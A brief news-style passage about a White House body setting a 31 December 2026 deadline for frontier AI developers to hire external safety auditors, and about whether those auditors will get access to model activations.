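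The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Developers could have auditors in place before Congress votes on any of the three proposals. Unless the White House specifies what the auditors may examine, their access to activations will depend on their contracts.
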